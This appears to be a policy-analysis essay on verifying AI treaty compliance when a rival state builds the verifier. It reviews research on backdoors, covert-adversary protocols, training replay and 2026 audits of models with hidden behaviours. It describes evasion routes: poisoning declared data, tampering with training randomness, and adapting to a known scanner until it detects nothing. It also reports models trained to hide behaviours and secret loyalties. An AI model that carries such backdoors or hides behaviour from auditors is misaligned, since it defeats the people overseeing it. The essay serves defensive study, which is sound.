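Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers and gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. Suppose it works with numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and B wants to know 7 + 5. B picks a random number, say 62, and asks the program for 7 + 62 and for 5 − 62. The right answers are 69 and 43. B then asks for 69 + 43 and gets 12. B never asks the program for 7 + 5, so an error planted there has no effect. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and B can repeat the process with other random numbers and accept the most common result.

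This works because the answer to one addition follows from the answers to others. The paper proves similar results where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or another of several simple kinds of function, including shallow decision trees. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the correct answers, not the model, so A can't undermine it by building the model differently. But no such structure is known for the question of whether a training run breaks a treaty. B can't add random numbers to a forbidden run and infer its verdict from the verdicts on the scrambled versions. The paper also describes its evidence for practical use as preliminary.

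B might instead try to recognise A's signal at the moment A uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker receives an honest function and a randomly drawn input, the trigger, and alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received. The defender can win efficiently if the function belongs to a class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for computer circuits in general.

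Even the favourable half of this result depends on the trigger being random. According to the paper, hiding the backdoor would be too easy if attackers could choose the trigger. A chooses its own signal, so B can't rely on the result.

A third method is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how much the signal changes the input. But A writes the settings and logs of its own training runs, and can make the signal larger than the noise.

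### Leaks, records and misbehaviour

If testing the verifier adds nothing to *d*, then *d* must come entirely from other sources. An engineer might defect, a spy might obtain A's plans, training records might contain a discrepancy, or B might notice that the verifier passed a run it should have reported. A has to take these possibilities into account, but B needs a numerical estimate of *d*, and they are hard to quantify.

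We consider only leaks, and we assume that each person who knows about the backdoor has the same independent chance of revealing it each year. A leak is likely to come after A has used the backdoor, so we assume that A keeps its gain and also incurs the penalty.

| People who know | Yearly chance that each reveals it | *d* over five years | Penalty needed (with *G* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 63% | 1.6 |
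| 20 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 3 | 1% | 14% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 67 |

The penalty needed in the last row is more than 40 times that in the first, and B cannot tell which row applies. A decides how many people to involve and picks the most loyal, and the group could be very small. In the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the builder follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers, so nearly everyone on the project could be honest and have nothing to reveal.

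For the same reason, records of the data and code might look in order. A could in principle give B a mathematical proof that it did the training correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers, and producing it would take considerably more work than the training itself.

B will notice the verifier misbehaving only if it has another way of seeing A's violations. If satellites and informants give B a good view of A's training runs, the chance of detection, *d*, may be fairly high, but B then has less need of the verifier. If B has few such sources, it depends more on the verifier and is less likely to detect a false report.

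Supporters of deterrence can reply that A doesn't know *d* either, and that a cautious government may hesitate to take a risk it can't measure. This is reasonable, especially if A has had trouble keeping secrets. But A's estimate will be better than B's, because only A knows how many people it told and how the backdoor works. B would be relying on A's caution in the cases where A has the most reason to be confident.

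### How states treat technology from a rival

Arms control agreements offer some evidence of what rivals will accept. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements in an Uppsala University dataset covering 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two parties, 58 of the 61 mechanisms had the parties inspect each other directly. In agreements among many parties, the parties did the inspecting in 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty in 26%, and an existing outside body in 21%.

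Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, use the same dataset, although they count 33 treaties. They describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They also found ten clauses that forbid a party to interfere with the other's own means of monitoring, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment. All seventeen are in bilateral agreements. These states took care to protect their ability to check for themselves, whereas B, if it accepted A's verifier, would be relying on an inspector supplied by the state under inspection.

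However, these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The agreements contain about three mechanisms each on average, so the 58 mechanisms were not all separate decisions. The figures also record who did the inspecting, not who made the instruments, and B's own inspectors could still have been using A's equipment. Most importantly, the Americans at Votkinsk could see a truck for themselves and didn't need a Soviet machine to identify its contents, so we can't infer from the record what they would have done if such a machine had been the only way to get an agreement.

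Recent American attitudes to Chinese AI are closer to B's problem. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in which the chairs of two House committees examine American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They find that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

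Many companies have made the opposite choice. The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that firms from start-ups to the largest corporations were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues against an outright ban on foreign models for similar reasons. It adds that a company can keep sensitive data to itself by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

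The two attitudes are compatible if the stakes differ. A hidden flaw in a customer-service model might cost a company some money, and few foreign governments would risk exposure to cause that loss. A treaty verifier is much closer to the sensitive uses the chairs want to protect. Their report is a political document that covers economic dependence and stolen technology as much as hidden behaviour, so it isn't evidence that any of these models has a backdoor. But a legislature that won't allow a rival's model into federal contract work is unlikely to approve a rival's verifier for the country's most advanced data centres, whatever penalty the treaty provides.

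The House Homeland Security Committee also describes a danger that doesn't require a backdoor. Chinese equipment from Huawei and ZTE spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models may be harder to trace, since users can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. A verifier would need regular updates as AI changes, and if B had no substitute, A could gain much influence over B just by threatening to withhold them.

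### A verifier that both sides build

Alternatively, A and B could jointly build the mutually trusted AI system that Scher and Thiergart consider, so that neither state has sole control of the verifier. The two states would agree on the training data and code, and each would keep a full record of the process.

They would also need to produce the random numbers together. For example, each side could choose a number from 0 to 9 at random and seal it in an envelope. They would then open both envelopes, add the numbers and keep the last digit. If B's choice was random and A couldn't see it, the result is random whatever A chose. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a protocol of this kind among several computers, at least one of which must be honest. Joint control of the randomness would deny A the means of tampering that the white-box proofs depend on.

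Joint building is difficult when one side has much more expertise than the other. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proofs of correct training suit a customer who knows what to train and only lacks the computers. These proofs are much harder to apply when the supplier also provides the know-how. If A is well ahead of B in AI, B's engineers may approve design choices that they don't fully understand. But if A explains everything, it teaches B how to build better models. Each side might also try to plant its own backdoor.

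Both states would also know the verifier thoroughly. Even models without a backdoor give wrong answers to certain slightly altered inputs, and anyone may be able to find these inputs. Either state could use a private copy of the verifier to search for a way to disguise a forbidden run. Building the verifier jointly can remove A's special advantage without making the verifier hard to fool.

A and B also have to be sure that the verifier they built is the one running. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure areas on chips that run only code both sides have approved. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and that methods for evaluating AI are still at an early stage.

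A and B could ask a neutral body to build the verifier. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate for a treaty among many countries, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. But they put inspectors' pay at existing agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on the most advanced AI. The inspectorate might have to recruit many of its experts from A and B, and B would then have to ask whom those experts really worked for.

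### Each side trusting only its own chips

The other alternative is for each side to rely on machines it built itself. One design, still at an early stage, keeps the two sides' electronics entirely apart. Data leaves A's data centre along an optical fibre, and a glass splitter, which contains no electronics, sends a copy to a computer that B built and installed there. For each output, B's computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the output changes. The computer sends only the hash back to B, after A has checked the message.

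Later, B chooses some outputs at random. In a sealed room at the data centre, A supplies the model and the original input, and another of B's computers repeats the calculation and checks whether the result has the right fingerprint and whether the treaty permits the work. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, so B learns whether A complied but not A's secrets.

Random audits let B put an upper limit on the rate of violations without guessing about A's engineers. If 300 random audits find nothing wrong, B can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the outputs break the rules, because if 1% did, 300 audits would miss them all only about 5% of the time. B has to recognise a violation when it examines one, but it can use its own software to do so.

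Even rare violations may be unacceptable, and random audits can easily miss them. If A produces a million outputs and only one is forbidden, 300 audits have a 0.03% chance of including it. The design is also better suited to checking a model's answers to questions than to checking training, which is what the agreement between A and B restricts. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so repeating part of a run could occupy the entire data centre. Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer, which might make it possible to audit a single group, but someone would still have to adapt the design to them. This kind of arrangement also can't monitor a data centre that A hasn't declared.

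B's computers also raise problems. A simple chip can calculate fingerprints, but repeating the work of an advanced model takes advanced chips, and B may not control any of the few factories that make them. A has to let a rival's machine handle its most valuable models, even if only in a sealed room. If B's software reports a violation, A can say that B invented it, and a third party may have to settle the dispute.

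B's own verifier may also be worse than A's. Suppose A's verifier would catch 99% of A's violations if it were clean and none if it had a backdoor, while B's would catch 60%. B does better with its own if the chance of a backdoor in A's is above about 39%. B should estimate that chance on the assumption that A intends to commit violations, since otherwise there are none to catch. A state that intends to break the rules and has been asked to build the verifier has an obvious reason to plant a backdoor first, so a chance above 39% is more plausible than it may seem for a state that has just signed an agreement.

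## The case for checks that catch a cheating builder with a known probability

B might accept A's verifier if the way A builds it and hands it over guarantees a minimum chance of exposing a backdoor. If B knows the chance is at least 50%, it can calculate the penalty needed to deter A. Cryptographers have designed procedures with such guarantees for ordinary computations, and nuclear scientists have proposed a similar one for measuring instruments. Doing the same for a trained AI model is harder because B needs some way of recognising a bad one.

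### An opponent who cheats but fears exposure

Secure computation lets people who distrust each other calculate something from their private data. Two companies could find out which had bid higher, for instance, without revealing either bid. They exchange messages according to fixed rules, called a protocol. Cryptographers traditionally designed protocols to withstand either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, or a malicious opponent, who may do anything. Protocols that withstood malicious opponents were too slow for most practical uses.

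Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed designing for an opponent between these two. A covert adversary is willing to break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. They expected to find such adversaries in business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure is embarrassing and costly. A is a covert adversary if its leaders are willing to plant a backdoor but worry about the consequences if B found it.

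A protocol of this kind has a deterrence factor, ε, which is the guaranteed minimum chance that the honest party catches an attempt to cheat. The guarantee covers every method of cheating that an efficient opponent could use, including methods nobody has thought of yet. If ε is 1/2, a cheater may still succeed half the time, and may then learn all the private data and dictate the result. How much the cheater minds being caught depends on the penalty, which ε doesn't measure.

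Aumann and Lindell considered two simpler definitions and rejected both. One would call an adversary covert if no efficient test could distinguish its messages from an honest party's, and would guarantee security only against covert adversaries. But an adversary that accepted even a small risk, such as exposure in one run out of a million, would not count as covert. The definition would guarantee nothing against it, and it might steal everyone's data in every run. In practice, the honest party also may not know of a test that would expose the cheater, and if the protocol specifies which tests to run, the cheater can study them and find a way to evade them.

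The other definition requires the protocol itself to catch every cheating adversary with a probability of at least ε. This is too strict, because an adversary that cheats in only 1% of runs can be caught in at most 1% of them, so no protocol could meet the requirement with ε = 1/2.

The final definition requires the chance of catching the adversary to be at least ε times the chance that it cheats successfully. If ε is 1/2, an adversary that could cheat successfully in 1% of runs must face at least a 0.5% chance of being caught. A therefore can't escape the deterrent by planting backdoors rarely, because cheating less often reduces its gains along with its risks.

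Aumann and Lindell also require that the chance of accusing an honest party be negligible. Otherwise, they point out, a cheater could blame a fault in the protocol. In the terms used earlier, α is practically zero, so a heavier penalty falls only on cheaters.

### Preparing ten copies and opening nine

The usual way to achieve a known ε is cut-and-choose. Aumann and Lindell apply it to a protocol in which one party, the builder, scrambles a program so that the other can run it without seeing the builder's private data. The recipient can't tell what the scrambled program does by looking at it, so the builder could substitute a different one.

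The builder therefore prepares several scrambled copies of the same program and gives them all to the recipient. The recipient chooses one at random to keep closed. The builder reveals the secret values it used for each of the others, and the recipient checks that those copies contain the agreed program. If any of them is wrong, the recipient has caught the builder cheating. Otherwise, the recipient runs the closed copy.

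With ten copies, a builder who corrupts one succeeds only if the recipient leaves that copy closed, which has a probability of 1/10. Corrupting two would be worse for the builder, because the recipient is certain to open at least one of them. So ε is 9/10 with ten copies, 1/2 with two, and 1 − 1/*n* with *n*.

This simple count assumes that the builder can't cheat elsewhere. In the longer version that Aumann and Lindell published in 2010, the protocol must also protect the step in which the recipient enters its own data. It needs three copies to catch cheating with probability 1/2, and ten copies raise that to slightly less than 9/10.

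As before, the penalty needed to deter a single attempt is *P* = *G*(1 − ε)/ε if discovery cancels A's gain, and *G*/ε if it doesn't.

| Guaranteed chance of catching A (ε) | Penalty needed if discovery cancels the gain | Penalty needed if A keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3*G* | 4*G* |
| 1/2 | *G* | 2*G* |
| 9/10 | *G*/9 | 1.11*G* |
| 99/100 | *G*/99 | 1.01*G* |

These penalties are much smaller than the 99*G* that B needs when its chance of discovery is 1%. If ε is 9/10, the embarrassment of exposure might be enough, provided B finishes its checks before the verifier goes into service. Aumann and Lindell likewise distinguish a weaker form of their guarantee, in which a cheater may learn the private data even when caught, from a stronger form, in which a caught cheater learns nothing. They compare the weaker form to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

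*From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2010) presents a protocol with an ε of 1/4. The participants run the calculation twice, once on the real data and once on dummy data, without knowing which is which. They commit to the results, and only then reveal which run was the dummy and check it for cheating. An opponent who cheats in one run has an even chance of picking the dummy and being caught, but the efficient version guarantees only a 1/4 chance of detection. It takes about twice as much work as a protocol with no protection against active cheating. The protocol requires an honest majority, so A and B couldn't use it alone, but it would suit an agreement that included several neutral states.

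In all of these schemes, the builder must commit before it learns which copies the other side will check, and it must be unable to back out afterwards. Suppose A delivers ten copies, learns that B is about to open the corrupted one, and announces that a fire has destroyed the records. B will be suspicious but will have no proof that A cheated.

Aumann and Lindell's basic definition allows a protocol to treat stopping halfway as cheating. They argue that a computer crash is a poor excuse because an honest party could restart from saved files. Cryptographers can also use oblivious transfer, in which the builder supplies locked answers to every possible check. The recipient can unlock only the answers for the check it has chosen, and the builder doesn't find out which check that was. A simpler equivalent for states would be to give a neutral party the sealed records of every copy before the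 draw.

### Evidence that other states can check

Even if B catches A cheating, B may be unable to prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi (2012) point out in *Calling out Cheaters* that in ordinary covert security, the honest party could have invented the record of messages that incriminates the other. In their example, a powerful company has little to fear from a citizen who catches it cheating if nobody believes the citizen.

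With public verifiability, an honest party that catches a cheater also obtains a certificate that anyone can check. Nobody can forge a certificate against an honest party, and the certificate reveals none of the accuser's private data.

Signing every message isn't enough, because a cheater could still stop before signing the one that incriminates it. Publishing the signed messages might also expose the accuser's secrets, and in some protocols a dishonest accuser could supply a false decryption key that makes an innocent message look like cheating. Asharov and Orlandi use a signed form of oblivious transfer, in which the recipient gets the answer to its chosen check along with the builder's signature on both the answer and the choice. The builder therefore signs any evidence against itself without knowing which check the recipient chose. The protocol has only slightly more overhead than one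 without certificates.

Public proof reduces the ε that B needs because it increases A's loss if the backdoor is exposed. Asharov and Orlandi derive a condition equivalent to *G*/(*G* + *P*), the threshold for *d* given earlier. If A would lose *G* when only B knows about the backdoor, B needs an ε of 1/2. If A would lose 9*G* when every government can verify the evidence, an ε of 1/10 is enough. *Honorific Security* describes a related scheme that speeds up the original calculation by having an outside arbiter do the checking afterwards and identify the cheater. Its protocol runs up to 2.37 times as fast as the leading covert protocols.

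For A and B, a certificate could consist of A's signed training records and a calculation showing that the training they describe doesn't produce the verifier A delivered. Any state with enough computers could repeat the calculation. The certificate would prove that A had broken the agreed procedure, but not that A had intended to plant a backdoor. The agreement would have to make the breach itself punishable, and other governments would still have to decide whether to act.

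### Choosing measuring instruments at random

Nuclear scientists have studied applying a form of cut-and-choose to devices that one state builds and another relies on. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead, but the detailed measurements are secret. The host therefore wants control of the instrument, which displays only a red or green light. This gives the inspector little reason to trust the light. B has a similar problem with A's verifier.

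*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) describes a procedure in which the host presents several identical instruments. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home for its engineers to take apart. The instrument used for the measurement never has to leave the host's control.

The number of instruments the inspector examines matters more than the number the host offers. Suppose the host tampers with one of ten, and the inspector uses one and examines another. The host has a 1/10 chance of success and a 1/10 chance of exposure. Otherwise, the inspector neither uses nor examines the tampered instrument. The penalty must be at least equal to the gain, *G*, just as with only two instruments. If the inspector examines nine and uses the tenth, a penalty of *G*/9 is enough.

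MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection works only if the inspector can recognise tampering in the instrument it takes home and be sure that nobody alters either instrument after the draw. The second condition is difficult to meet when one instrument stays in the host's building. They recommend building instruments from small modules, which are easier to transport and examine.

In a later paper, *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) add joint development to the procedure. Both sides design the instrument together, and neither may include a "black box", a part the other doesn't fully understand. MacArthur and colleagues also want the instrument to be simple and to do as little as possible beyond its task. They concede that the practicalities of random selection are poorly understood and that guarding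 the instruments could be expensive.

Software makes the guarding easier, because B can compare fingerprints to confirm that the verifier it examined is identical to the one A installed. But a large AI model is close to a black box, so B could be unable to recognise a backdoor however many copies it took home to examine.

### Replaying the training

A cryptographer who opens a scrambled program can compare it with a definite right answer. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to repeat its training from the recorded data, code and random numbers, and check whether this produces the same weights. Neither Aumann and Lindell nor Asharov and Orlandi discuss trained models, so applying their guarantees to A's verifier is an inference that holds only in part.

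Copying cut-and-choose exactly would be wasteful, because A would have to train ten verifiers and B would have to repeat the training of nine. Cryptographers leave one copy closed because opening it would expose private data, but ten verifiers trained by the same method would all reveal that method. B would do better to check the verifier it will use. If B repeats the whole training run, it will notice any departure from the records. If that costs too much, B can repeat stretches chosen at random after A has sealed the records.

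Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, calculate the chance of catching a backdoor by repeating part of the training. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals, which divides the run into stretches that the checker can repeat. If the trainer needs to tamper with only one step, the chance that the checker repeats that step equals the fraction of the training the checker repeats. In one of their examples, the checker repeats 5 of 45 stretches, so the chance is 11% and B would need a penalty of 8*G*.

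This is the worst case, because further training may weaken a backdoor and force A to tamper again to reinforce it. If A had to tamper with 10 of the 45 stretches, B would have about a 73% chance of repeating at least one of them. But B can't count on A having to tamper more than once, so B can guarantee only the 11% chance.

Jia and colleagues had several servers repeat the same stretch and looked for outliers. In a test where half the servers each inserted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the dishonest servers. It assumes that some servers are honest and that the dishonest ones don't collude. B could satisfy part of this assumption by using its own computers.

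Honest training often gives slightly different results each time, which complicates the comparison. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. That order may vary between chips, or even between schedules on the same chip. B would therefore have to tolerate small differences, and A might hide its tampering among them.

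Recent work has largely removed this obstacle for smaller models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training anyone can repeat step by step on various kinds of ordinary hardware and get a bit-for-bit identical result. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and reports exact matches for all 2,100 steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats of the training. The checker can raise the chance of rejecting a bad run by checking more. They tested models of up to 2 billion parameters. A verifier able to understand the most advanced training runs might have to be much larger.

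B also has to prevent A from choosing the random numbers. B could supply them itself, as Goldwasser and colleagues mention, or generate them jointly with A. A must not choose the order of the training data either, because, as Jia and colleagues note, a trainer can create a backdoor just by rearranging clean examples.

### What a perfect replay would miss

A could put the backdoor in the training data and record the data truthfully. B would repeat the training, get exactly the same weights, and find nothing wrong. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this limit in its method for checking every training step. The method saves about two thirds of the work by repeating only the updates to the model's last layers. It can catch a trainer who declares clean data and secretly uses poisoned data, but not one who truthfully declares the poisoned data.

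So if the backdoor is in the data, the highest ε that replaying the training can guarantee is zero. Replay forces A to leave the backdoor in material that B can read, which may be easier to search than billions of weights. But B would have to search a vast collection of text for examples that A had designed to look harmless, and nobody can guarantee a success rate for that. B could choose the data instead, or insist on public data collected before the negotiations began. Either would make it harder for A to plant anything, although the verifier might perform worse without A's specialised examples.

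If A builds the verifier by fine-tuning one of its existing models, B can replay the fine-tuning perfectly and still miss a backdoor that was in the original model, so B has to be able to check the training from the very beginning. B also needs to examine the ordinary software around the model, which could discard the model's verdict when A's signal appears.

The amount of computing B needs depends on how large ε has to be. Suppose A trained the verifier on 10,000 chips for 60 days. B would need 1,000 similar chips for 60 days to repeat a tenth of the training, and would have to threaten a penalty of 9*G*. It would need 5,000 chips for the same period to repeat half, but could threaten a penalty of only *G*. B can work on many stretches at once because each starts from a saved version of the model. *OPEN-1B* uses this to divide the work among independent auditors, since replaying the entire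 run on one machine is infeasible. A and B could divide the work among neutral states in the same way.

Secrecy may be a greater obstacle than cost, since B needs the data, the code and many intermediate versions of the model to replay the training. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that work on verification could advance a rival's capabilities. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A similar compromise would be to build the verifier with older methods that A doesn't mind revealing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices on AI chips with designs entirely open to inspection. The devices would need enclosures that even a determined state couldn't break into.

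If A is willing to disclose everything, B can achieve a known ε against tampering with the training process, but not yet against poisoned data. Baker and colleagues say that technical checks in general need more research, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat them before states can trust them.

### Testing for two trojans out of four

A can choose where to hide its backdoor, and B may not be able to check every place thoroughly. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar problem for a company that buys chips from a manufacturer it doesn't trust. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip that stays inactive until certain conditions occur.

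In the numerical example, the manufacturer inserts one of four types of trojan, which do damage of 1, 2, 4 and 12 if the buyer misses them. The buyer can test for only two types at a time. If one of those is the type inserted, the manufacturer pays a fine, which is the same for every type. Both sides randomise their choices, and the manufacturer gains whatever the buyer loses.

Saad and colleagues find that the manufacturer breaks even at a fine of about 3, which the condition *G*/(*G* + *P*) explains. The buyer must test for a trojan that does damage *V* with a probability of at least *V*/(*V* + fine) to stop the manufacturer from profiting from it.

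| Damage if the buyer misses the trojan | How often the buyer must test for it, with a fine of 3 | How often, with a fine of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 57% | 33% |
| 12 | 80% | 60% |
| Average number of tests needed | 2.02 | 1.24 |

The buyer can run two tests, so a fine just above 3 is enough. This is only a quarter of the damage the worst trojan can do, because the buyer can test for that trojan most of the time.

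Saad and colleagues also consider players who misjudge probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of risky decisions, people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. When both players do this to a moderate degree, the break-even fine rises to about 4. At a fine of 8, the buyer now tests for the two most damaging trojans 55% of the time, and the manufacturer turns to the less damaging ones, which the buyer tends to neglect. The buyer's average gain falls by 30%, from 2.19 to 1.54.

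B might make the same mistake by concentrating on the most frightening backdoor, so it would be wise to set the penalty above the calculated minimum. But how far above depends on how people are assumed to misjudge the odds. When both players distort the probabilities severely, the manufacturer always inserts the worst trojan and the buyer always tests for it, so the manufacturer always pays the fine.

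The manufacturer in this game has no honest option and must insert a trojan even when the fine makes every choice unprofitable, so the model can't show how often a real manufacturer would decide to cheat. If the manufacturer could choose honesty for a payoff of zero, a fine just above the break-even point would deter it, provided the buyer had committed to the testing rates. Saad and colleagues chose the damage figures for illustration because they had no data on real cases.

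The model's most favourable assumption is that a test never misses the type of trojan it looks for. If each test caught its trojan only half the time, the buyer would have to test for the worst type every time, and the break-even fine would rise from about 3 to 12. If the manufacturer had a fifth type that none of the tests could find, it would use that one, and no fine would deter it.

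## How often hidden behaviour in AI models is found

In the trojan game, the buyer knows how well each test works. B doesn't know how well its own backdoor tests work, but researchers have begun to measure this kind of testing on AI models. They plant hidden behaviour in some models, leave others clean, and see whether auditors who haven't been told what the behaviour is can find it. The detection rate is the share of tampered models that the auditors catch, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that they wrongly flag.

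Results published in 2026 range from almost no detections to a perfect score, partly because the auditors had different levels of access. Some could see only a model's outputs, while others could also study its training data, or its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

### Outputs only

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, each with backdoors that produced openly malicious replies. The auditor couldn't see the weights and didn't know the triggers. It began with an ordinary request, such as how to make coffee, and fed the model's reply back as the next request, up to ten times. As this repeats, the text tends to drift towards the model's training data and may come to include a trigger.

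This happened in 23 of 1,067 steps, or about 2%. That figure is far too low as an estimate of *d*, because an auditor needs to catch a model only once and this one started 20 chains of requests on each model. Of the 120 chains, 23 (19%) set off a backdoor, and the auditor caught five of the six tampered models at least once. It also raised two false alarms in 1,185 steps on six clean models. Both were on the same model, which had mentioned surveillance in an innocent context.

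Running more chains might never have caught the sixth model. Half of the chains succeeded on the easiest model and none succeeded on the sixth, so B couldn't count on the 19% success rate applying to each new attempt.

The method also relies on recognising a malicious reply. A's backdoor would make the verifier answer "no violation", which an honest verifier also answers most of the time. B could show the verifier only violations that B had staged, so that every "no violation" verdict would be wrong, but a one-word verdict is too short for the text to drift.

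Auditors may do better if they can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Hasan and Hossain cite an earlier scanner, BAIT, which used this information on 153 language models and scored 0.98 on average. The score is the chance that a scanner rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Hasan and Hossain add that a builder who adapts to BAIT can evade it.

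In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested subtler behaviour in larger models. They made 56 versions of a model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it didn't admit to when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation. Others appeared only on certain subjects, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an AI agent that wasn't told which behaviour to look for. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

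An agent that could only chat with the model under investigation succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model under investigation. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

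One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The chat-only agent rarely found this. Another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of two such models. A single well-chosen tool can therefore raise a very low detection rate to a high one, though auditors may not know in advance which tool to use.

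All 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so these results don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. B's task would also be different, because B knows roughly what A's backdoor would do and needs to find out whether there is one, whereas the agent knew that each model had a hidden behaviour and had to identify it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits of a model's outputs mostly missed narrow secret loyalties, in which the model covertly favours a particular person or group under limited conditions.

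### Weights and activations

Access to a model's internals helps only if the auditor can make sense of them. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent five tools that read or altered activations. On the easiest group of models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against admitting their behaviour, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

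The agent also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. The low success rates may therefore reflect the weaknesses of this agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, as much as the limits of auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier contest in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. AI agents have also become much more capable, and B would presumably use the best one it could get.

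In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for finding backdoors that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorised text and ranks pieces of it by how closely their effect on the model resembles a trigger's. The tests covered models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false positives.

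Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner seems suited to a backdoored verifier, which would always respond to A's signal with "no violation". But an honest verifier also gives that response often, so a sudden certainty of it would stand out less than a bizarre reply from a chatbot.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter would reveal it in text produced without a prompt. Only one of 512 passages had anything to do with the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise rather than the complete scanner, but it suggests that the 88% may not carry over to other kinds of backdoor.

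An auditor can also look for a backdoor without running the model. Khilar compared the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the original and several clean fine-tuned versions, looking for the word, or piece of a word, that the tampering had affected unusually strongly. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, then tested it on new triggers in two models with less than half a billion parameters. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the real trigger.

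The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. B might be unable to use the method, because it requires a trusted original model to compare against, and A may have built the verifier from an original of its own.

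Khilar also acted as a builder who knows how the method works. The method's score then fell from perfect to zero, although the auditor had the same access and skill, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

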